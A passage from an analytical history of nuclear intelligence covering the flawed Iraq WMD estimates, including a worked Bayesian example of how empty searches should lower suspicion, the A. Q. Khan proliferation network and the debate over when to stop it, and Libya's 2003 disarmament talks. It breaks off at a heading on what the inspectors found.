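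The CIA had a better case on whether the tubes could work as rotors. Tests at Oak Ridge showed that they could enrich uranium, though inefficiently. A prototype Iraq built with German help before the Gulf War was four to five times as productive. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that the only centrifuges Iraq had made without much foreign help had thick aluminum rotors. This argument was reasonable but showed only that the tubes were usable. Iraq was also seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, far more than any country with a secret program had ever run.

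The precise manufacturing standards that Iraq demanded were harder to explain, and an analyst in Washington would have been unlikely to guess the reasons for them. The Survey Group eventually learned that Iraqi engineers had tightened the standards in the hope of making inaccurate rockets more accurate, and in some cases to look effective to their superiors.

Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. In its dissent, printed in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the bureau noted that the Iraqis had made unusually little effort to keep the tube purchases secret. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion on other grounds that the Commission found very thin. One of its analysts told the Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war"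 and say that Iraq was not rebuilding. The analyst denied any political pressure, and the Commission found none on any agency. Still, the remark suggests that the approach of war made some conclusions harder to state.

### The uranium documents

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. The estimate mentioned the deal but left it out of its key judgments. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome what appeared to be the supporting documents. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted them, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies until several months later. On 28 January 2003 Bush told Congress that Britain had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

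The IAEA recognized the papers as forgeries as soon as it received them. They had misspelled words, forged signatures and wrong official titles, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its reports in April 2003, after the invasion began.

British officials continued to defend their version of the claim. A review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, concluded in July 2004 that the claim had been well founded because it rested on intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999, not on the forgeries. Butler was judging whether the claim had been reasonable given the evidence at the time. The Survey Group, which could question the Iraqis, found no sign that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. It found one offer, from a Ugandan businessman, which Iraq appears to have turned down.

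### Why Iraq behaved as if it had weapons

Iraq's conduct made this weak evidence look stronger. It had obstructed UN inspectors for years and stopped cooperating altogether in 1998. The WMD Commission wrote that when someone acts like he is hiding something, "it is hard to entertain the conclusion that he really has nothing to hide."

According to the Survey Group, Saddam expected in 1991 that sanctions would be short, and he planned to keep some undeclared weapons while they lasted. When the inspections turned out to be more intrusive than he had expected, he had his son-in-law Hussein Kamel secretly destroy large numbers of these weapons. Iraq had never admitted to having them, so it kept few records of the destruction and later had little evidence to prove that they were gone. The papers it released after Kamel defected in 1995 made matters worse by confirming how much it had concealed.

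Iraq also had some things to hide. It had the germ weapons factory at Al Hakam until 1996, and it kept together scientists who could restart the work later. Its intelligence service ran undeclared laboratories that tested poisons. Inspectors were often right when they sensed that officials were lying, but the officials were lying about old programs and options for the future, not an existing arsenal.

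The third reason was Iran, which Iraqi leaders considered their main enemy. Saddam wanted the UN to believe that he had disarmed and Iran to suspect that he had not, but he could not fully convince one without undermining what he wanted the other to think. This explanation depends heavily on interviews with prisoners, but it fits what one source told American intelligence before the war, that admitting to having no such weapons would be suicidal in the Middle East.

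Saddam also kept the truth from his own side. According to Duelfer, only six or seven senior officials probably knew of the decision to halt the programs. The generals were surprised when Saddam told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and many senior commanders apparently still believed that some chemical weapons remained. An American spy on the general staff might therefore have reported in good faith that the weapons existed. Compartmentalization had similarly kept most of Biopreparat's staff from knowing what they were working on.

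Saddam agreed in late 2002 to let the inspectors back, but by then it was "far too late", according to Usborne's report of the Survey Group's account.

### What an empty search should change

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an empty search should matter. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

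The numbers here are invented. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a country has a hidden program. Inspectors search and find nothing. If a program exists, there is a 0.6 chance that they will miss it. If none exists, there is a 0.95 chance that they will find nothing; the other 0.05 allows for old debris or innocent equipment that looks suspicious. The probability that a program exists, given that the inspectors found nothing, is then:

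(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.30 / 0.775 ≈ 0.39

Even though the inspectors are more likely than not to miss a real program, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that one exists from 0.5 to 0.39. A second, equally good search that finds nothing would lower it to about 0.29, and five in total would lower it to about 0.09, if the searches are independent. Repeated visits to the same buildings with the same methods are not independent, so they lower it by less.

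Now suppose the analyst decides that an empty search only shows how well the country hides things. This raises the estimated chance that a search would miss an existing program from 0.6 to 0.95. Finding nothing is then equally likely whether or not a program exists, so the probability of a program stays at 0.5 however many searches find nothing. If the analyst goes further and counts an empty search as evidence for the program, he or she must, to be consistent, become less suspicious whenever inspectors find something.

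American analysts did reason this way. In a memorandum on the mobile germ factories, the CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden." When Iraq said, truthfully, that the aluminum tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army's experts called this a cover story and counted it as further evidence of deceit. The Commission concluded that nothing could have convinced some analysts that the centrifuge theory was wrong.

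Analysts can also mistake an increase in surveillance for an increase in activity. American satellites more than doubled their coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002. Analysts who did not know the extent of this increase saw more trucks in pictures of ammunition depots and concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. Much of the apparent rise in activity may have been due to the additional photographs.

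### The empty cavern at Kumchang-ri

In North Korea, a search settled a suspicion about one site. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that a large excavation at Kumchang-ri, in the northwest of the country, would hold a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Either would have broken a 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium work. The press reported the suspicion in August 1998. After long negotiations, during which the United States promised food aid, an American team visited in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished and almost empty tunnel complex. The State Department reported that it contained no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction, and was not well suited to either. A second visit a year later found no significant change.

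North Korea had had about nine months in which it could have removed equipment, but it could not easily have changed the size and layout of a cavern cut into rock. If there was only a 0.05 chance that visitors to a site meant for a reactor would see nothing incriminating, and the other numbers from the example stay the same, the probability of a reactor site falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The United States treated the result in roughly this way. It dropped the specific charge but said that it could not rule out some other nuclear use.

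The visit showed that Kumchang-ri was a false alarm, but it was much weaker evidence about North Korea as a whole. A country with a hidden nuclear program would probably not have put it in the one cavern it had agreed to open, so finding that cavern empty should barely have changed the odds that there was a program elsewhere. North Korea was acquiring uranium enrichment technology around that time, and it showed a centrifuge plant to American visitors in 2010.

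### The fear of missing another program

Saddam's record gave analysts good reason to fear underestimating Iraq's weapons programs again. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they found that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the U.S. intelligence agencies' joint estimates, later said that in 2002 analysts worried they "may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991."

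This is a strong argument for starting with a high probability, and the WMD Commission accepted that the initial suspicion was reasonable. With the numbers above, an analyst who starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5 is still at 0.85 after one empty search. But the argument does not justify ignoring that search, and five independent empty searches would bring the analyst below 0.5.

Inspectors had missed Iraq's nuclear program when they could visit only declared sites, but in 1991 they uncovered much of it within months once they could go almost anywhere. The inspectors who returned in November 2002 had similarly broad powers, so their failure to find weapons should have counted for much more than the clean reports of the 1980s. But they had only about four months, and UNSCOM had needed four years to expose the germ program. A cautious analyst could still have suspected small stocks in early 2003,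 but high confidence in hundreds of tons of chemical agent and a fleet of germ factories was harder to defend.

Analysts also had a reason to assume the worst, because they expected American troops to face whatever weapons Iraq had. A commander may sensibly issue gas masks even if the chance of a chemical attack is only 10 percent, because an attack on unprotected troops would do so much harm, but that harm does not make the attack more likely. The estimate took something of a worst-case approach but did not disclose it. The CIA, by contrast, explicitly called its approach aggressive in a paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Butler's review likewise found that overreaction to earlier errors had colored British assessments.

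The agencies could have guarded against both errors by seriously considering whether Saddam had destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions. In 12 years they produced no analysis of that possibility. The senior intelligence officer for the region told the Commission that the idea was so far from what analysts believed about Iraq that it would have been very hard to publish, even as a devil's advocate exercise.

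## A network watched for years before it was stopped: A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory until 2001, also headed a nuclear smuggling business. By the spring of 2000, American and British intelligence had good evidence that he was selling gas centrifuges to other countries. Some American intelligence staff were listening in on the business and telling almost nobody, while their colleagues wrongly concluded that Iraq had rebuilt its nuclear program. The public did not learn of Khan's sales until early 2004.

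The *gap between detection and exposure* is the time during which a rival service knows of a program but keeps quiet. The service may want to protect a source or learn more before it acts, and its government may need something from the country it would have to accuse. All of these reasons applied to Khan. Measuring his secrecy only by the date of public exposure therefore overstates how long he stayed hidden by almost four years, because the people watching him already knew about his network.

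### How Khan got the designs

Khan, a metallurgist who had studied in Europe, started work in May 1972 at FDO, a Dutch engineering firm. FDO was a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British-Dutch-German venture that developed centrifuges to make fuel for power plants. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, writes that Khan visited Urenco's plant at Almelo within a week, with his employers' consent but without clearance.

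India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered his services. Late that year, the Dutch partner had him translate documents on two German centrifuges, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to the designs. On 15 December 1975, he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The contacts were probably as useful as the blueprints, because Pakistan could not yet make most of the parts itself. The BBC journalist Gordon Corera said in a talk, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), that Khan and his supporters reject the charge of theft and say he simply learned a lot on the job.

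In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan control of enrichment, independent of Pakistan's atomic energy commission. Khan's laboratory developed two centrifuges from the German designs. The P-1 has an aluminum rotor, while the P-2 has one made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that lets it spin faster and enrich more uranium.

### What the Dutch and Americans knew in the 1970s

Dutch intelligence began monitoring Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he was asking about technical matters outside his own work. In October 1975 FDO moved him off enrichment work. Laufer also reports that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could keep watching him. Laufer dates these requests to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Khan was already living in Pakistan, so either the Dutch would have had to arrest him on a trip to Europe or the first request came earlier than Laufer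 says.

In 1978 a British company sold Pakistan electronic devices used to run centrifuges, and the resulting investigations pointed to Khan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of that year, and Washington came to rely on Pakistan to get supplies to the Afghan resistance. It sent Pakistan about $600 million a year through the 1980s. American law required the administration to certify annually that Pakistan had no bomb, and Corera said it kept certifying this when the opposite was fairly obvious.

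The Dutch could not prove that Khan had stolen the designs. In 1983 a court convicted him in his absence of writing letters to obtain secret nuclear information, but he won on appeal because he had never received a proper summons.

During this period, Western governments were watching a man who bought equipment for his own country's program. In 1979 they could not have known about his export business, which did not yet exist. But their early tolerance may have helped create it. Corera thinks that action against Khan's suppliers in the 1980s might have kept the network from developing further.

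### From buying to selling

Khan's buyers had won over Urenco's suppliers by paying more than the asking price. By the mid-1980s he was reportedly ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and the laboratory had spare P-1 parts as it moved on to the P-2. The first known major sale took place in 1987 in a Dubai hotel room, where Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs. Khan was not there. Corera told the Carnegie Council that several European businessmen attended and that Khan received less than a quarter of the money. The businessmen had profited from supplying Pakistan and seem to have looked for more customers.

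The export business was hard to see because it used many of the same companies and shipping routes as the import business, which Western services had already uncovered. An agency watching the orders saw Khan buying large numbers of centrifuge parts, as it expected him to. Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official working against proliferation from 1991 to 2001, told the Los Angeles Times that officials knew Khan traveled a lot but thought the trips were for imports. Nobody seems to have planned to use the imports as cover for the exports.

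Khan was not especially discreet. From 1987 his laboratory published technical papers on centrifuge design that Western governments would have classified. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* counts these articles among the first hints that he was willing to share the technology, and describes them as possibly a form of advertising.

### Workshops, brokers and front companies

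The division of labor is clearest in the network's largest order, from Libya, for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. Each centrifuge has about 100 different parts, so the order came to roughly a million pieces. Albright and Hinderstein describe about half a dozen key workshops, which the network chose for particular parts. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and ring magnets. Tradefin Engineering in South Africa built the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and draws it off, and tried but failed to make the steel rotors. Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, made fixed aluminum parts in Malaysia.

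Brokers connected the workshops. The most important was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who organized production and handled the money. In December 2001 he signed a $13 million contract with SCOPE for 25,000 aluminum components. SCOPE's representatives later said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, oversaw the work at the factory. His father Friedrich had dealt with Khan since the 1970s, and his brother Marco kept the family firm's accounts.

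The network used front companies to hide where its goods were going. According to Swissinfo's *Lessons not yet learned in Tinner nuclear case*, the Tinners bought aluminum in Singapore, had it made into components in Malaysia and Switzerland, and sent these to Turkey for assembly. The goods then went to a Dubai company that the family controlled, which posed as the final customer and secretly shipped them on to Libya. Dubai's free zone suited this scheme because officials there checked very little.

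A manufacturer in this chain might see only one kind of part and a plausible buyer, much as most workers on the Manhattan Project saw only their own task. The network could also stay small. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, put the number of key people at upwards of 50, while Biopreparat had needed tens of thousands of staff. But the Khan network had no state security service guarding its workshops abroad, and its members had to telephone and email one another across several countries.

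### What Khan sold, and when

The table follows Laufer's chronology except where it names another source.

| Customer | Date | What the network supplied | Uncertain or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 | Centrifuge designs | Whether Iran also got a weapon design, then or later; Iran denies it |
| Iran | About 1989 to 1995 | More than 2,000 parts and assemblies; 500 complete P-1 machines, according to Albright and Hinderstein | Pakistan says the shipments ended in 1991; Iran denies receiving P-2 machines |
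| North Korea | From about 1997 | Centrifuges, drawings and technical data | The start date, the quantity, and whether it ended in 2001 or 2003 |
| Libya | 1997 | 20 complete P-1 machines and parts for 200 more | Little |
| Libya | September 2000 | Two sample P-2 machines, followed by the order for 10,000 | Little |
| Libya | 2001 | 1.87 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | Whether it came from North Korea or Pakistan |
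| Libya | Late 2001 or early 2002 | Drawings of a Chinese warhead | Who else got copies |
| Libya | December 2002 to October 2003 | Aluminum P-2 parts from SCOPE | Little |

The North Korean entry has the weakest support. In Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*, an American intelligence official said that Khan had shipped "the whole package" in bulk. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary by Daniel Salisbury for a British defense institute, puts the number at about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Salisbury's figure is closer to the few sample machines that Albright and Hinderstein describe, and is probably safer to use.

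Khan's offers did not always lead to a sale. In late 1990 he offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment, but the Iraqis suspected a trap and asked for a sample first. UN inspectors found a memo about the offer in 1995 that might have exposed the export business eight years early, but it had little effect because they could not establish whether it was genuine. Egypt apparently turned him down as well. In 1997 he told an audience in Damascus that Syria should have nuclear weapons, and got a cold reception.

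By Albright and Hinderstein's figures, the 500 P-1 machines could have made about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year, while Libya's full plant could have made enough for ten bombs. But the designs and samples may have mattered more than the number of machines, because Iran used what it learned from them to develop its own centrifuges.

### When the West noticed the exports

The CIA heard in 1989 that Khan was providing centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, according to two former officials who told the Los Angeles Times they had read the reports. Einhorn read about the link in 1991. He and his colleagues later assumed that it had ended and that Iran was turning to Russia instead, but Khan was still supplying Iran.

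James Lawler, a retired CIA officer who led the team against Khan, gave a similar account in a November 2025 interview with the Indian news agency ANI. "We were very slow," he said in The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network*, adding that the agency had not imagined Khan would turn to exporting. If the 1989 reports existed, the CIA had been told, but most of its officers had not changed their minds.

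In late 1998 American intelligence picked up evidence that Khan was trading enrichment technology for North Korean missiles. The following January, Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott asked Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to stop the trade, but Washington was not confident enough to name Khan. Sharif replied that the cooperation with North Korea involved only conventional weapons.

If the export business started with the Dubai sale of 1987, it attracted specific suspicion about two years later. The evidence on Libya in April 2000 can reasonably count as confirmation, 13 years after the start, and public exposure followed nearly four years later. The longest interval was the 11 years between suspicion and confirmation, and Western services were hardly looking for much of that time.

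### How the services got inside

Pakistan guarded its nuclear facilities closely. But Libya's order was too large for Khan's laboratory to fill from its own stock, so the network relied on production abroad, which was easier for outsiders to reach. The Washington Times (2004) reported that American agencies put Khan under electronic surveillance in 2000. "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms," said George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time.

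By September 2000, British and American intelligence services knew that the network was mass-producing centrifuge parts. A full assessment in March 2002 found that the network had moved its base to Dubai and was manufacturing in Malaysia. A few months later, the services concluded that it was central to a Libyan weapons program.

Lawler also said that after returning to CIA headquarters in 1994, he developed front companies that posed as ordinary suppliers and sold faulty equipment to illicit programs. No more than ten people at headquarters worked on this full time, he said. His account needs some checking, because he was describing his own successes two decades later. ETV Bharat's *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals were On AQ Khan's Payroll* (2025) called him the former head of the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division, but the biography in SpyEx's *James Lawler* says he ran a unit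 within it.

The account of the sabotage has some outside support. Space War's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*, relaying New York Times reporting, says the Tinners helped the CIA sabotage equipment bound for Libya and Iran. WHYY's *Peddling armageddon* introduces an interview with Douglas Frantz, a journalist critical of the CIA's handling of Khan, and mentions an agent codenamed "Mad Dog" who recruited a Swiss machinist with drinks, dinners and blackmail. Lawler says Mad Dog was his nickname. It is unknown how much the faulty equipment slowed any nuclear program.

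It is also unclear when the Tinners started working for the CIA. Press reports say the agency recruited Urs in 2000 or 2001. At the family's trial in Switzerland in 2012, Friedrich said he had made the first contact himself and that a $1 million contract with a CIA front company was dated 18 June 2003. Albright and Rietz, who attended, noted that Urs did not contradict him. The later date was less awkward for the CIA, because if Urs had been its source since 2000, he was overseeing production of centrifuge parts for Libya while working for the agency.

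The judges could not establish the full truth about this. Under American pressure, the Swiss government had secretly ordered the destruction of about 900,000 computer files, including any that showed the family's link to the CIA. Prosecutors rebuilt their case from surviving copies, and all three Tinners pleaded guilty to helping Libya's weapons program from the late 1990s to June 2003. The court thought they had turned on Khan because they feared the consequences of refusing the CIA and wanted money while Tahir was slow to pay, and it doubted that they had acted on principle.

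A Libyan source suggested to Time that the mole was instead Tahir. He said that American officers had played his government a tape of a 1997 meeting in Casablanca attended only by Khan, Tahir and two Libyans, and he believed that Tahir had worn a microphone. This evidence is thin, because the CIA could have bugged the room. Tahir also spent four years in Malaysian detention, which does not look like the protection that the source said Tahir had been promised.

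### The BBC China

In August 2003, workers in Malaysia loaded five containers of centrifuge parts from the SCOPE factory onto a ship. According to a press report reposted in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, American satellites followed the cargo to Dubai, where it was relabeled "used machinery" and transferred to a German-owned freighter, the BBC China. The Tinners say they tipped off the CIA about the shipment, though the CIA had already penetrated the factory.

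On 4 October the BBC China made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted and took those containers to a guarded warehouse. According to a book by the journalist Ron Suskind that Arms Control Wonk (2006) discusses, Urs Tinner slipped out of Malaysia at about the same time with his personnel file and a hard disk of technical drawings.

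Lawler told ANI that the ship was carrying hundreds of thousands of nuclear components, which is almost certainly too high. Laufer describes the cargo as components for 1,000 centrifuges. A complete set would be about 100,000 pieces, and SCOPE made only some of the parts. RUSI refers to thousands of components.

The officials also missed centrifuge parts from Turkey, which stayed on board the ship and reached Libya in March 2004. Libya had renounced its weapons program by then and reported the parts' arrival.

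The seizure was useful to the CIA and MI6, its British counterpart, mainly because it gave them evidence they could show other people. Until then, presenting their evidence to Libya or Pakistan would have meant revealing a tapped telephone or an informant. A crate of centrifuge parts proved the trade without revealing much about how the agencies had found it. They kept the seizure secret at first, while they confronted the Libyans with it in private.

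### The confession

General Pervez Musharraf, who took power in Pakistan in October 1999, forced Khan out of his laboratory in March 2001. He later admitted that suspicions about Khan's exports were a critical factor in the decision. At the time, however, he praised Khan at a retirement banquet, and Khan kept running the network from outside the laboratory.

In Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025), Lawler says the turning point came when Tenet personally showed Musharraf "absolutely incontrovertible evidence" against Khan. Corera independently reports such a meeting, in a New York hotel a few months before December 2003. The account of Musharraf's furious reply, which gives the article its title, depends on Lawler's word.

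Musharraf also acted more slowly than Lawler's version suggests. His government at first resisted arresting a man whom most Pakistanis considered a national hero. It was under pressure from the IAEA too, whose inspectors had seen centrifuges of Khan's type at Natanz in Iran. In early 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell telephoned Musharraf to warn him that the United States would go public within weeks.

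On 4 February 2004, Khan confessed in English on Pakistani television. He said he had initiated the transfers himself and called them an error of judgment. Musharraf pardoned him soon afterward but kept him under house arrest.

### Whether to stop the network or keep watching

Officials had argued for years about whether to stop the network or keep watching until they understood it well enough to destroy all of it. "We could have stopped the Khan network, as we knew it, at any time," Einhorn told the Los Angeles Times. Those who favored waiting won, and some of them were protecting their sources. After the attacks of September 2001, Washington also needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda.

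John Wolf, who ran the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, called the result "a textbook case of government doing things right". George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, could not see what waiting had gained, since Iran had obtained centrifuge technology and nobody knew what North Korea had. The publisher Simon & Schuster, summarizing a book by Frantz and Catherine Collins, calls the operation "too little, too late", citing Iran.

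Iran is a poor example for this argument. Most of its known purchases from the network were complete by 1995, and its last known contact was in about 1999, so stopping Khan in 2000 would have been too late to prevent them. The West failed on Iran because it neglected to follow up the reports of 1989, not because it decided to gather more intelligence.

Libya is a much better example. Apart from the first P-1 machines, nearly everything the table lists for Libya arrived after April 2000. The warhead drawings came at least 18 months after the two services had concluded that Khan was running a smuggling ring and that Libya was probably a customer. Wolf was unsure whether either service knew about the drawings before Libya handed them over. *Case Study*, the WMD Commission's chapter on Libya, says that American intelligence learned that the network had supplied a weapon design, but does not say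 when it learned this.

Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of the network's designs, even though Libya could hand over its centrifuges. From 2002, members of the network were putting centrifuge designs on CDs in Dubai. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reported that Swiss investigators who seized the Tinners' computers in 2004 found designs for weapons smaller and more sophisticated than the one in Libya's plans. There is no proof that anyone bought these designs.

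The case for waiting is strongest for 2000 and 2001, when the services were still finding out where the network made its parts. Einhorn's qualification "as we knew it" matters because a raid in 2000 might have left unknown workshops and brokers free to carry on. Corera told the Carnegie Council that officials considered blowing up plants in Malaysia and rejected the idea. Prosecution was not much easier, since a broker could claim he thought the parts were for an oil company. Even after the network was exposed, courts in only a few countries convicted anyone, and most of those convicted spent little time in prison.

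That case became much weaker during 2002. The March assessment had already located the base in Dubai and the production in Malaysia. That summer, members of the network realized they were under surveillance and began shredding papers and deleting emails, so the investigators were also losing evidence as they kept watching. The first shipment from SCOPE left in December, and three more followed before the services intervened. The services learned more in that time, particularly about Libya, but not enough to find the Turkish parts on the BBC China.

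Libya surrendered what it had bought and never built a bomb, as Wolf's side can fairly point out. But the Libyan government made that decision for its own reasons, and Corera calls it a lucky break. Western intelligence services had spent more than three years watching Libya collect parts for a bomb factory, and it could have chosen to keep them.

### What Pakistan's government knew

Musharraf's government maintained that Khan had acted alone. Khan said the same in his confession but later claimed that he had only followed orders. Neither version is very reliable. The government wanted to avoid blame. Khan's confession came with a pardon, and he was trying to restore his reputation when he changed his account.

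Researchers generally judge the Pakistani government's role differently for each customer. Albright and Rietz conclude that Khan had no government authority for the sales to Iran and Libya and that he exceeded what the government had approved for North Korea. Corera also considers Khan mostly a lone actor, but thinks Pakistani officials had a good idea of the North Korean deal. It would have been hard for them not to know, since military officers traveled with Khan and some of the centrifuges reportedly went on Pakistani military cargo planes. Pakistan also wanted North Korean missiles and was short of foreign currency in 1996. Khan said that General Jehangir Karamat, a former army chief, knew about the exchange, but Karamat denied it.

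Lawler says that Khan had some generals and leaders on his payroll, but that this did not make the sales a state policy. Several outlets carried the claim, but all took it from the same interview. Bribes would explain why officers failed to report what they saw, and would also mean that only parts of the state knew.

Pakistani officials could have found out more if they had wanted to. Albright and Hinderstein blame successive Pakistani governments for denying reports about Khan and blocking investigations for almost two decades. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier unrelated to A. Q. Khan, replied that the American warnings had been too vague to act on. That is plausible for the years before 2003, since Talbott had not named A. Q. Khan. By keeping its sources secret, the United States gave Pakistan an excuse to do nothing.

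Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan in person. The IAEA could only submit written questions. According to Corera, its questions and the CIA's went through Pakistan's intelligence service. Khan died in 2021.

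## A program given up by its owner: Libya in 2003

On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it had been working on banned weapons and would get rid of them. The CIA and MI6 already knew about many of its nuclear purchases from watching Khan's network. But much of what outsiders know about Libya's weapons comes from Libya, which opened its sites and let American and British teams remove the equipment.

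This is *exposure by renunciation*, in which a program's owner decides to end it and shows outsiders what it contained. The United States also chose when to reveal its stealth aircraft, but it kept them and continued to protect the details. An owner giving up its weapons has less reason to hide them. Outsiders can check their earlier estimates against what the program contained, and the owner may show them things they never suspected. They still depend on the owner's honesty, because they see mainly what it chooses to show them.

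### A visible chemical plant and a less visible nuclear program

In 1984 Libya hired companies from about a dozen countries to build a "pharmaceutical factory" at Rabta, in the desert southwest of Tripoli. About two thirds of the main building was equipped to make medicines, but behind an interior wall Libya produced mustard agent, an oily liquid that burns the skin and lungs. The medicine side made one of the mustard agent's ingredients, which flowed through a pipe that left the building and came back in on the other side of the wall.

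This cover story lasted only a few years. In 1989 the United States accused Libya of making chemical weapons at Rabta and threatened air strikes. In March 1990, Libyan workers painted scorch marks on undamaged buildings and burned tires to fake a major fire. Libya shut down the mustard line later that year.

American officials made a similar accusation in 1996 about tunnels at Tarhuna, southeast of Tripoli, which Gaddafi said were for an irrigation project. Lewis (2007), an arms control specialist, suspected that this intelligence was wrong, since satellite images show few features that distinguish a chemical weapons plant. But Libya turned out to have a warehouse of production equipment for Tarhuna, still in shipping crates. The Americans seem to have been right about the tunnels' purpose, although Libya never finished the plant.

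The nuclear program had no large secret factory like Rabta. Libya had a Soviet-built research reactor at Tajura, which was under IAEA safeguards. Between 1984 and 1990, Libya irradiated several dozen small uranium samples there and extracted a little plutonium without telling the agency. Most of its other nuclear technology came from abroad in crates, gas cylinders and boxes of documents, all of which it could keep in ordinary warehouses. The equipment for the largest centrifuge order came from 13 countries.

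Some suppliers did not know they were working for Libya. In 1986 engineers at a foreign company drew up detailed designs for four nuclear facilities, including a pilot plant to extract plutonium. The engineers told the IAEA that they knew the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but did not know who the client was.

Rabta became public about five years after the 1984 contracts, while Libya's enrichment work, which began in the early 1980s, did not become public for about 20 years. This difference overstates how well the nuclear program was hidden, because for much of that time there was little to find. A foreign expert helped the Libyans with centrifuges until 1992 without producing a working one. Large purchases began only in the late 1990s, and Western services noticed them within about three years.

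### Nine months of secret talks

In March 2003, as the United States and Britain prepared to invade Iraq, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his foreign intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told MI6 that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) describes in detail what followed. Tobey, who had served on President Bush's National Security Council staff, interviewed nine former American, British and IAEA officials but no Libyans, so his account is much better on Libya's actions than on its motives.

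A British intelligence official took the message to George Tenet, the CIA's director, on 21 March, the day after the war began. Within a week Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed to test it through their intelligence services. Stephen Kappes, a senior CIA officer, led the American side. In mid-April Kusa admitted to him that Libya had violated nearly every arms control treaty it had signed. But Kusa wanted a sign of good faith before Libya disarmed, and he said nothing about verification. Two more meetings, in May and August, made little progress.

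In early September Gaddafi met Kappes in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He ranted for almost 15 minutes, then calmed down and said he wanted to "clean the file". He objected to inspections but thought "visits" by experts might be acceptable.

The visits had still not been arranged when American and Italian officials removed the centrifuge parts from the BBC China in early October. On 7 October a British intelligence officer confronted the Libyans with the seizure. They replied that people who knew nothing about the talks had ordered the shipment before the talks began. They then agreed to let an American and British technical team visit from 19 to 29 October.

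The Libyan officials the team met had not been told who the visitors were, and some seemed to suspect that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty. The team packed its bags and threatened to leave, which won a few concessions. When the Libyans showed them one type of Scud missile, the team asked where the Scud Cs were. The visitors left knowing that the Libyans were still holding back, particularly on the nuclear program. In late November Kappes and his British counterpart presented more evidence. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted to a nuclear weapons program and a stock of mustard agent, and showed the team their warhead documents.

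The Libyans were still reluctant to discuss their banned weapons in public, and the draft statement they brought to London on 16 December did not mention them. Robert Joseph of the National Security Council and William Ehrman of the British Foreign Office insisted on a specific commitment for each category of weapon. Blair telephoned Gaddafi on 18 December, and after more editing Libya's foreign minister made the announcement the next day. Libya renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, agreed to keep only missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometers, and promised to admit inspectors, according to Kile in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological*.

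The American and British governments had kept the talks secret for nine months, mainly by telling very few people. Secretary of State Colin Powell learned of the Libyan approach only in September. Joseph believed the negotiations succeeded because the State and Defense Departments did not know he had gone to London.

The removals began soon after the announcement, partly because officials feared Gaddafi would change his mind. A chartered plane took the warhead documents out of Libya on 22 January 2004. Three days later a US Air Force C-17 landed at a former American air base near Tripoli (Tobey, 2014, *A message from Tripoli, Part 4*). The first shipments included uranium gas, missile guidance sets and important centrifuge parts. A ship collected the bulkier equipment in March.

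### What the inspectors found

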